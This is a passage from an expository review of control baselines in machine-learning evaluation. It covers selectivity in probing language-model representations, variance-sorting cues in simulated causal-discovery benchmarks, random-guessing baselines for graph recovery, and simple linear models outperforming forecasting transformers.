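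Hewitt and Liang found much the same with ELMo, a pretrained language model with two LSTM layers. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have at least one hidden layer. Their second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. For this task, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores pairs of words. In the matching control task, each word type has one fixed target, which is the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

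| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

(First layer of ELMo, accuracy in percent. The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

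For parts of speech, the larger MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe but memorised far more. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it lowered the MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech, which fits Zhang and Bowman's results, but it reduced accuracy too much on dependencies.

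The choice is harder for dependencies, because the MLP is 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe and a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the MLP here and constrain it in other ways.

### A tie in accuracy

Hewitt and Liang also built a random baseline by putting an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, which ELMo computes from each word's letters. The baseline therefore lacks only what ELMo learned about context. It is stronger than Zhang and Bowman's baseline, whose word vectors were random too.

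| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | MLP: real | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

(Parts of speech, in percent.)

ELMo's second layer and the untrained LSTM give nearly the same part-of-speech accuracy. The second layer is 0.3 points ahead with the linear probe and 0.1 behind with the MLP. But its control score with the linear probe is about ten points lower, so word identity is harder to read from it. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe that tags parts of speech equally well from this layer must be using something other than word identity that ELMo learned in training.

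The argument is plausible but indirect. A control task measures how much a probe can memorise when there is nothing else to learn, which doesn't show what the same kind of probe relies on when the labels are real. Similarly, a model that can answer an inference problem without the premise may still use the premise when it has one. The dependency task gives more direct evidence of what training added. On that task, the bilinear probe scored 84.5% on the second layer and 79.9% on the untrained LSTM, so accuracy alone distinguishes the two.

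### The same information as the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned the preference for weak probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is never below it. The best available probe therefore gives the closest estimate, however complex it is, and a deliberately weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

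This definition has the awkward consequence that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does. A network such as BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, and processing can't add information about the tags T, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, then the activations determine the sentence, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal.

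The proof doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a randomised network that gives different sentences different representations. This helps explain why Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM did so well once the probe had enough examples. Training can change how easily a probe extracts the information, but not how much information there is.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. Real words are ambiguous: "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control task every word has a single tag, so the best possible model is a lookup table with no learned parameters, and its accuracy is

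1 − (share of test tokens with unseen words) × (share of tags other than the most common one).

In the invented example above, this is 1 − 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.97. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although knowing a language includes having memorised many words.

In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, the MLP mistook names like "Environmental Systems" for plurals, because of the final "-s", more often than the linear probe did. They suggested that the MLP was combining clues that the network had kept separate. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP was more accurate overall, so the linear probe should mislead researchers more often. The two teams use probes for different purposes. Pimentel and colleagues' argument holds for estimating how much information is present. But a researcher who asks what form the information takes has a reason to restrict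 the probe, because the restriction defines the form being tested for.

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions. A control function c strips the context from a representation and leaves only the word type. The "gain" is the information that the full representation adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (2020) estimated how much the activations of multilingual BERT add to a baseline in eleven languages. It used two controls as baselines. One was fastText vectors, which are trained on large amounts of text but ignore context. The other gave each word its own code, which contained no prior knowledge about the word. Conditional probing, a later method, also measures what activations add to a baseline.

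| Task and language | H(T), bits | BERT's gain over fastText | BERT's gain over word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 (11.4%) |
| Parts of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 (17.1%) |
| Dependency labels, English | 4.48 | 0.55 (12.2%) | 0.89 (19.9%) |
| Dependency labels, Turkish | 3.95 | 0.05 (1.2%) | 0.89 (22.4%) |

(Percentages are shares of H(T).)

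BERT beat fastText at predicting parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task is a poor test of what a network encodes about context, since the word alone is nearly enough to predict its part of speech. BERT beat the word codes in every language, but part of that lead comes from better representations of individual words, which fastText also provides.

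The true gain for Turkish can't be negative, because removing context can't add information. The estimate came out negative because the probes learned from limited data and fell further short of the ideal on BERT's vectors than on fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers should measure how easy information is to extract, although they don't propose a measure.

### Counting the cost of learning

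Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed such a measure. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the tags. The sender has to transmit the tags in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, the sender divides the tags into blocks and transmits the first without any help, at log₂ K bits per tag for K possible tags. Both sides then train the same probe on the tags sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

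L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags in block i + 1 | their activations),

where n₁ is the number of tags in the first block and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose 1,000 tags of four kinds are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 200 bits with any representation. With representation A, the probe learns fast and uses 0.5 bits per tag in the second block and 0.3 in the third, for a total of 200 + 150 + 180 = 530 bits. With representation B, it uses 1.5 bits per tag in the second block and 0.3 in the third, for a total of 200 + 450 + 180 = 830 bits. The two probes perform equally well after enough training, but B's code is 300 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to reach that performance.

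The method reduces the kind of comparison that Zhang and Bowman made at 1%, 10% and 100% of the data to a single number. Researchers still have to compare that number with the one for a randomised network.

### Two controls that disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where random labels and a randomised network led to opposite conclusions. They had GPT-2, a small transformer language model, output the tag directly instead of attaching a classifier to it. To do this, they put a series of trainable vectors, called a prefix, before the text and trained only those vectors. They compared this method with logistic regression (a linear probe) and an MLP, on both the pretrained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

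| Model | Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Pretrained GPT-2 | logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Randomised GPT-2 | trained prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Randomised GPT-2 | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Randomised GPT-2 | logistic regression | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

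(Parts of speech, accuracy in percent. Always giving the most common tag scores 12.58 on the real tags and 6.58 on the random ones.)

The prefix barely beats always guessing the most common tag on the randomised network, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. But it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the pretrained network. Li and colleagues prefer the randomised network as a control. They point out that accuracy on random tags fell for every method when the weights were random, so a control task measures the representation as well as the probe.

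This is a fair objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. It matters less for Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, where they used one type of probe throughout and relied on differences between the representations.

The randomised network also has a limitation as a control, because it doesn't show how much a prefix can memorise in a pretrained network. A prefix works by steering GPT-2's computations, and a random network has no useful computations to steer. In the pretrained network, the same method learned 74% of a set of arbitrary tags that GPT-2 can't have learned beforehand, and only the control task reveals this memorisation.

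The MLP's 47.89% on the randomised network is also surprisingly low compared with the 93.8% that Zhang and Bowman got from an untrained LSTM. The networks and datasets differ, but Li and colleagues also trained their probe for only one pass through the data, while Zhang and Bowman trained theirs until it stopped improving. Too little probe training makes a randomised baseline look weak and the pretrained network look better than it should.

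### Random labels for positions

Hewitt and Liang assigned a random tag to each word type because they feared that probes would recognise words. Other tasks have different likely shortcuts and need controls that test for them.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out reasoning steps before they answer. They copied the activations at one token of this reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activations alone, and tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The experiments covered 25 tasks and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

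Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could exploit this by reading only a token's position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For the "origin" control, they drew a random label for each position and gave it to every activation there, so a probe that read position perfectly would get every label right. For the "within-position" control, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at the same position. This kept each position's true success rate but made the labels independent of the question.

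The metric for the probes was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recovering example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

(Averages over the 25 tasks, at one late layer of each model.)

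The origin control shows that the activations contain some information about position. The within-position control shows that this information helps little in predicting the real labels, which makes that control the better baseline for the claim that the probe does more than track position. The scores corrected against this baseline are 0.63 for Llama and 0.56 for Qwen. All 50 probes beat their within-position controls, but Qwen's probe scored 0.524 on a causal judgement task, slightly below its origin control.

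The shuffle does not prevent another shortcut. A probe that only recognised easy questions would still beat both controls, because each question supplies one set of activations per position, so any comparison at the same position is between different questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas found no significant link between a task's probe score and the model's accuracy on that task, but this is only weak evidence about easy and hard questions within a task. Scoring the probe only on pairs of tokens from the same piece of reasoning would rule out this shortcut.

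Shuffling the label at each position separately also breaks up runs of equal labels. Activations from one piece of reasoning resemble each other, so a dataset with thousands of tokens may contain far fewer independent examples. Exchanging whole sequences of labels between questions would preserve these runs and estimate more realistically how high a control probe can score by chance.

The right control also depends on where researchers test the probe. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied probes from one task to another, they dropped the origin control because random labels for positions in one task are unrelated to those in another. The within-position controls scored 0.518 and 0.507 in this test, close to chance, and the real probes beat them by 0.145 and 0.123 on average.

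### Random directions for deletions

Researchers often test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by deleting the direction the probe found and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this deletion may remove none of the information. In a small network that tracks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, a probe scored 0.987. After the deletion, a newly trained probe scored 0.988, because the network had also stored the same information in other directions.

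Jiang therefore repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction, stopping when no linear probe beats chance or a fixed limit is reached. Each further deletion damages the network regardless of what it removes, so Jiang also deletes the same number of random directions for comparison. In a transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, with 128 directions per layer, deleting 32 directions found by probes removed 83% of the network's above-chance accuracy, while deleting 32 random ones removed 4%. This is good evidence that the network uses the information. With 100 directions, the losses were 93% and 59%, so most of the damage would have occurred with any 100 directions.

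The bracket task also has a shortcut. Nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a probe can read it from any representation that keeps a running count of tokens. Probes already reach near-perfect accuracy on the transformer's first layer. Jiang therefore also tested whether the probe could identify which brackets were still open, using positions where the count doesn't help.

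## 2021: sorting variables to recover a causal graph

The benchmarks in the last two sections used text that people had written or labelled. Causal discovery researchers usually generate their own data, so they know the correct answer to every problem. But the way they generate the data can still leak the answers.

Causal discovery, or causal structure learning, means using data to work out which variables cause which. The result is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Each variable is a node, an arrow (edge) runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows leads back to its starting node. A causal order lists the variables so that every cause comes before its effects. Unlike an ordinary statistical model, a causal model also predicts what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) stresses that learning a causal model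 from data always relies on assumptions.

The assumptions are necessary because different graphs can fit the same data. The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, its reverse, and the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ all imply that X₁ carries no further information about X₃ once X₂ is known. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. If effects are linear and the noise is normally distributed, observations can't distinguish graphs in the same class unless the researcher knows something more, such as the size of the noise.

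Few real datasets come with a reliably known causal graph, so researchers test their algorithms on simulated data. They draw a random graph, a random weight for each edge and a random noise variance for each variable, then compute every variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. Two scores are common, and lower is better for both. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the estimated graph into the true one. The structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph wrongly predicts how changing the first affects the second. A low SID depends mostly on getting the causal order right.

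### A cue in the variances

Suppose a simulator draws the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with both weights equal to 1.5 and independent noise of variance 1 in each variable. An effect inherits the variance of its cause, multiplied by the squared weight, and adds noise of its own:

Var(X₁) = 1

Var(X₂) = 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25

Var(X₃) = 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.31

Sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance gives the causal order, without any analysis of how they relate to each other.

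Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this happens in most simulations with commonly used settings. They defined varsortability as the share of directed paths that start at a variable with lower variance than the one they end at:

v = (paths along which variance rises + ½ × paths with a tie) / (all directed paths).

A pair of variables counts once for each distinct length of path between them. The example has three paths (X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and X₁ to X₃), and variance rises along all of them, so v = 1. A value of 0.5 means that the variances give no information about the causal order, and 0 means that sorting by increasing variance gives the causal order in reverse.

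An effect with a single cause always has a higher variance than that cause if the weight linking them is above 1 in absolute value. Benchmarks often draw absolute weights uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and choose the sign at random, so two thirds of the weights are above this threshold. Smaller weights may also be enough, because the effect's own noise adds to its variance. For a directly linked pair with no other connection, Reisach and colleagues calculated that the effect has the higher variance with a probability of at least two thirds, and above 0.93 if the cause has no causes itself. Variance then accumulates along longer paths. In their simulated linear graphs, varsortability averaged above 0.94.

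To show how far this cue alone can go, they wrote a baseline called sortnregress, which takes fewer than 20 lines of Python:

1. Sort the variables by increasing variance.
2. Regress each variable on all the variables before it, with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and draw an edge for every coefficient that remains.

The penalised regression is a form of the Lasso, which minimises

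mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute coefficients).

The baseline sets λ using a standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of coefficients. In the example, regressing X₂ on X₁ gives a coefficient of about 1.5. Regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂ gives about 0 for X₁ and about 1.5 for X₂. With enough data, the baseline therefore finds the two true edges and no others.

The result depends on the units. If someone records X₁ in centimetres instead of metres, its variance becomes 10,000 and the sort puts it last. Standardising the data, which means subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, gives every variable a variance of 1 and removes the cue completely. (For a transformer built from a known program, the analogous baseline would sort its components by norm.)

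### NOTEARS on raw and standardised data

The number of possible graphs grows so fast with the number of variables that algorithms can't try them all. NOTEARS, a method from 2018, avoids the search by adjusting a whole matrix of weights W at once. It minimises

(1/n) ‖X − XW‖² subject to tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

where X holds n observations of d variables and W ∘ W squares each entry of W. The trace adds up all routes through the graph that return to their starting point, so the constraint holds only if there are no cycles. GOLEM, a later method, replaces the squared error with a likelihood. One version, GOLEM-EV, assumes equal noise variances and another, GOLEM-NV, allows unequal ones. Both NOTEARS and GOLEM had recovered simulated graphs with surprising accuracy.

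The squared error itself favours ordering variables by increasing variance. For the first two variables of the example, the model X₁ → X₂ leaves a total variance of 2 unexplained: 1 from X₁ and 1 from the noise in X₂. The reverse model leaves 3.56 unexplained, 3.25 from X₂ and 0.31 from X₁, so the true direction has the lower error. After standardising, both directions leave 1.31, so the error no longer distinguishes them.

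Reisach and colleagues ran these methods on 1,000 observations simulated from graphs with 10, 30 and 50 variables. They repeated each setting ten times, on both raw and standardised data. On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. On standardised data, NOTEARS, GOLEM-EV and a greedy search that also minimises squared error did far worse.

Standardised variables all have the same variance, so sortnregress regresses them in a random order. The team used this version as a control and called it random-regress. Only the order differs between the two methods, so the gap in their performance measures what the variances contribute. In a separate experiment with graphs covering the full range of varsortability, sortnregress beat the control when varsortability was above 0.66, did worse when it was below 0.33 and performed about the same in between. The team had to discard many simulated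 models to find enough with low varsortability.

Sorting by variance also works in non-linear simulations. An even simpler baseline skips the regression and draws every possible edge from lower to higher variance. On four kinds of non-linear data, its average SID ranged from 1.9 to 25.2, compared with 22.3 to 63.1 for a random order.

The drop after standardising is weaker evidence against NOTEARS than it may appear, because standardising also changes the noise variances. In the example, they go from 1, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.31 and 0.12. Minimising squared error amounts to assuming that they are equal, and a sound method may fail when its assumptions no longer hold. Two further results, however, support the explanation by variance. GOLEM-NV improved after standardising, as Reisach and colleagues had predicted from its first optimisation steps, which favour edges that point towards low-variance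 variables. The continuous methods also failed to recover the Markov equivalence class on standardised data, which in theory requires no knowledge of the noise scale. Reisach and colleagues still describe the importance of the first steps as a conjecture.

NOTEARS tied with sortnregress on raw data, so the benchmark could not show that NOTEARS did more than sort. In a climate competition at NeurIPS 2019, ordinary regression on raw data had already outperformed dedicated causal discovery algorithms.

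### What remains after standardising

Standardising removes the differences in variance but not the pattern that produced them. In the example, the correlation rises from 0.83 between X₁ and X₂ to 0.94 between X₂ and X₃, because noise makes up a smaller share of each variable further down the chain. Reisach and colleagues used this pattern to decide which way a chain runs. Their rule picks the direction in which the regression coefficients between neighbours tend to grow, and on standardised data these coefficients are the correlations.

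| Variables in the chain | Size of weights | Variance sort, raw | Variance sort, standardised | Correlation rule, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 2 | 97.5 | 50.1 | 73.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 2 | 98.7 | 50.2 | 86.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 to 2 | 99.4 | 50.0 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 65.7 | 50.3 | 55.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 62.6 | 51.2 | 56.1 |

(Share of chains with the direction correct, in percent. Guessing gives 50.)

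With normally distributed noise, a reversed chain fits standardised data exactly as well as the true one, so the rule can't infer the direction from the data alone. It works because simulators draw all weights from one range and all noise variances from another, and these draws rarely produce a chain whose correlations decrease along the causal direction.

The correlation rule needs to know in advance that the graph is a chain. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, found a cue that works on any graph and doesn't depend on units. They regress each variable on all the others and compute the share of its variance that the regression explains:

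R² = 1 − (variance left unexplained) / (total variance).

R²-SortnRegress is sortnregress with the variables sorted by R² instead of variance. Replacing variance with R² in the formula for v gives R²-sortability. The values for the example are as follows.

| Variable | Total variance | Left unexplained by the other two | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| X₂ | 3.25 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| X₃ | 8.31 | 1 | 0.88 |

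Standardising does not change these R² values. Sorting by them gives the order X₁, X₃, X₂, which is right for two of the three pairs, so the R²-sortability is 0.67. The sort puts X₃ before X₂ because X₂ has both a cause and an effect that help predict it, while X₃ has only a cause. The regression step then reverses the edge between X₂ and X₃ and adds a false one from X₁ to X₃, for an SHD of 2. In a longer chain with the same weights and noise, only the last two variables are in the wrong order, so with ten variables, 44 of the 45 pairs are right.

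The 2023 team tested the new baseline on standardised data from 1,000 simulated models, each with 20 variables and 40 edges. Half of the graphs were Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every edge is equally likely, and half were scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many connections. The team compared the baseline with PC, which tests variables for conditional independence, and FGES, which searches for the graph with the best score. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with R²-sortability close to 1, the baseline outperformed PC and matched or exceeded FGES. On scale-free graphs, it outperformed both except where R²-sortability was lowest. Sorting the same data by variance did no better than a random order.

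Reisach and colleagues also worked out when the cue should be strong. In a chain, the first variable's noise contributes to the last variable's variance in proportion to the product of the squared weights between them. If the average of log |w| over the weights w is above zero, that product grows without limit as the chain gets longer, and the last variable's R² approaches 1. For weights between 0.5 and 2, the average is 0.16, so the condition holds. Their main experiment used weights between 0.5 and 1, for which the average is −0.31, yet many of those graphs had an R²-sortability well above 0.5. The chain analysis leaves out variables with several causes, which accumulate variance from all of them.

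Standardising each variable as the simulator generates it, before it influences the next one, works better than standardising the finished data. In the example, both correlations are then 0.83 and the R² values are 0.69, 0.82 and 0.69. One pair is in the right order, one is in the wrong order and one is tied, so R²-sortability is 0.5. With normal noise, reversing the chain leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so no rule could find its direction. Simulations of this kind, called internally standardised models, appeared in 2025.

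### Scale in real data

Variance can be real evidence about causes. Reisach and colleagues cite a proof that a linear model with normal noise has only one possible graph if the noise variances are equal or known. They conclude that researchers can and should use any information that variances carry about the causal order.

It is hard to check whether the measured scale is the right one, and the choice of unit is often arbitrary, as between dollars and yuan. Using the same unit for both variables doesn't solve the problem. In one of the 2021 paper's examples, a dart player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may vary much less than the cause.

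Simulated variances also grow implausibly fast. If the example chain continued to ten variables, the standard deviation of the last would be more than 50 times that of the first. After standardisation, the tenth variable would be almost an exact copy of the ninth, with noise making up 0.04% of its variance. Few real systems are likely to resemble either the raw or the standardised data.

The evidence from real data comes mostly from one dataset, a set of 853 measurements of 11 variables in a protein-signalling network. Experts have agreed on a graph with 17 edges, which serves as the truth. In 2021, Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of 0.57 on resampled versions of these data, and the 2023 paper reports 0.65. Both are much closer to 0.5 than the values in simulations. R²-sortability was higher, at 0.82 on the full data and 0.79 on average over 30 resampled versions. The 2023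 team ran the same algorithms on those 30 versions:

| Method | Mean SID | Mean SHD |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 11.4 |
| Variance sort | 45.1 | 15.5 |
| R² sort | 48.1 | 14.4 |
| FGES | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| Random order | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| Empty graph | 53 | 17 |

PC's corrected score is (52.6 − 43.7) / 52.6 = 0.17, with the random order as the baseline and a perfect SID of 0 as the ceiling. The variance sort did slightly better on SID than the R² sort, even though the data were more sortable by R². One dataset with a graph that may contain errors is not enough to determine how sortable real data are, and Reisach and colleagues call this an open problem. They recommend reporting benchmark results separately for different levels of R²-sortability and including the R² sort as a baseline.

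### Random graphs with the same number of edges

A sorting baseline tests for one particular cue. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, proposes random guessing as a negative control, to show what an algorithm would score if it ignored the data. New algorithms are usually compared only with existing ones, and that comparison can't show whether any of them works.

Petersen gives exact results for the skeleton of a graph, which records which pairs of variables are adjacent (joined by an edge) but not the direction of the edges. Let M be the number of possible pairs, T the number of true adjacencies and G the number of guessed ones. If the guesser picks pairs at random, the number of correct guesses follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful from an urn:

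P(k correct) = C(T, k) × C(M − T, G − k) / C(M, G),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average number correct is G × T / M. Dividing by G gives the expected precision, T / M, and dividing by T gives the expected recall, G / M. By chance, precision therefore depends only on how dense the true graph is, and recall only on how many edges the algorithm draws.

A graph with 10 variables has 45 possible pairs. If 20 of them are adjacent and an algorithm guesses 20 at random, it gets 8.9 right on average, so its average precision and recall are both about 0.44. Random guessing gets 12 or more right in 5.7% of cases and 13 or more in 1.4%. An algorithm with 12 correct guesses, a precision of 0.60, would therefore just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance, and its baseline-corrected score would be (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.28.

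Chance precision falls quickly in larger graphs with the same number of edges per variable. With 50 variables and 100 true adjacencies, it is 100 / 1,225, or 0.08. Averaging raw precision over graphs of different sizes therefore combines scores with very different chance levels. In Petersen's most extreme example, the true graph has five variables and 8 of the 10 possible edges. The median precision of 1,000 random graphs with seven edges each was 0.86, and their median recall was 0.75.

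Chance scores are harder to derive by formula for metrics that involve edge direction, but researchers can simulate them. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, did this for GLM-DAGMA, a relative of NOTEARS that handles yes/no data with a logistic model and counts with a Poisson model. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they counted the edges in the graph that GLM-DAGMA produced, drew a random graph with the same number, and scored both by SHD. They compared equivalence classes, so the score did not penalize errors in edge directions that the data could not reveal.

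| Data (10 variables, Erdős–Rényi graphs) | GLM-DAGMA | Random graph | Empty graph, approximately | Corrected score against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, about 10 true edges | 2.3 | 16.9 | 10 | 0.86 |
| Logistic, about 40 true edges | 16.7 | 33.5 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Poisson, about 10 true edges | 2.7 | 17.9 | 10 | 0.85 |
| Poisson, about 30 true edges | 7.6 | 32.0 | 30 | 0.76 |

(Mean SHD. The values for the empty graph follow from the number of true edges, since each missing edge costs one point.)

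The random graph matched or beat GLM-DAGMA in fewer than 1% of repetitions in every setting that Deng and colleagues tested. An empty graph is sometimes a harder baseline than the random one, and it has a lower SHD in three of the four rows. This is because a wrong guess usually adds two points to the SHD, one for the false edge and one for the true edge it missed. GLM-DAGMA also beats the empty graph, but on the sparse logistic graphs its corrected score is 0.77 against the empty graph, compared with 0.86 against the random one.

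Comparing an algorithm with random graphs can't show whether it exploits the variances, because sorting the variables by variance would easily beat random graphs too. Deng and colleagues guarded against this exploitation by using internally standardised models, but only in separate simulations with normal noise. For the Poisson data, they had to use sparser graphs to keep the simulated numbers from overflowing, which suggests that values grow rapidly along the causal order. They did not run a sorting baseline, so a simple sort may be able to achieve some of GLM-DAGMA's lead on count data.

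## 2022: one linear layer against forecasting transformers

In 2022, a single linear layer outperformed a series of transformers designed for forecasting on the benchmarks that the transformers' developers had chosen. In causal discovery, sorting had succeeded because simulators left a cue in the data, but forecasting researchers mostly use real measurements, and no method has access to the future values it has to predict.

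### The task and the three models

A forecaster receives the last L values of one or more time series, called the look-back window, and predicts the next T values, called the horizon. In long-horizon forecasting, T usually runs from 96 to 720 steps. The main metric is the mean squared error (MSE). For one series and one window it is

MSE = (1/T) Σⱼ (x̂ₗ₊ⱼ − xₗ₊ⱼ)², for j = 1 to T,

and researchers average it over all series and all windows in the test period. They first standardise each series with the mean and standard deviation of its training period. Always predicting the training mean would therefore score about 1 if the test period resembled the training period.

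*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces this protocol to Informer, a transformer model from 2021. The usual datasets cover road occupancy on San Francisco freeways (Traffic), the power consumption of 321 customers (Electricity), weather readings, exchange rates, the weekly share of patients with influenza-like illness (ILI), and the load and oil temperature of electricity transformers (the four ETT datasets).

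Autoformer and FEDformer followed Informer. Autoformer separates trend from seasonal variation, and FEDformer also works with frequencies. All three predict the whole horizon at once. The baselines in their papers predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in as input, so errors accumulated. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that predicting everything at once explained much of the transformers' lead. They tested this with the simplest models that do the same. If x is the window of one series, the models are

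Linear: x̂ = Wx

NLinear: x̂ = W(x − xₗ) + xₗ

DLinear: x̂ = W₁m + W₂(x − m)

W, W₁ and W₂ are matrices with T rows and L columns. NLinear subtracts the last value xₗ from the whole window and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series has shifted since training. DLinear uses a moving average m over 25 steps as the trend and forecasts the trend and the remainder separately. Each model applies the same weights to every series and does not use relations between series. With a window of 96 and a horizon of 720, DLinear has about 140,000 parameters and FEDformer has about 20.7 million.

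| Dataset | Linear | NLinear | DLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | Repeat last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.203 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.373 | 1.647 |
| Traffic | 0.466 | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.626 | 0.660 | 0.864 | 2.811 |
| Weather | 0.326 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.403 | 0.419 | 1.059 | 0.465 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.964 | 1.033 | 0.643 | 1.195 | 1.447 | 2.478 | 0.823 |
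| ILI | 2.390 | 1.819 | 2.368 | 2.857 | 2.770 | 5.264 | 5.893 |
| ETTh1 | 0.624 | 0.440 | 0.472 | 0.506 | 0.514 | 1.181 | 1.339 |
| ETTh2 | 0.698 | 0.394 | 0.605 | 0.463 | 0.515 | 3.647 | 0.588 |

(MSE, lower is better. The horizon is 720 steps, or 60 weeks for ILI.)

Over nine datasets and four horizons, the best linear model had a lower error than the best transformer in all 36 comparisons. Its error was more than 20% lower in 21 of them and less than 1% lower in the closest. But Zeng and colleagues chose the best of three linear models separately for each comparison. On ETTh2 at the longest horizon, NLinear was the only one of the three to beat FEDformer, and repeating the last value beat the other two.

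The linear models also had longer windows than the transformers, 336 steps against 96, because Zeng and colleagues found that linear models underfit short windows and transformers overfit long ones. The difference matters on ETTh1. When Zeng and colleagues separately tested the plain Linear model with only 96 steps, its errors (0.400 to 0.515) were higher than FEDformer's at all four horizons. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, later ran FEDformer with six window lengths and kept its best result in each setting. DLinear still had the lower error in 29 of 32 settings, so unequal windows explain little of the overall result.

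### Repeating the last value

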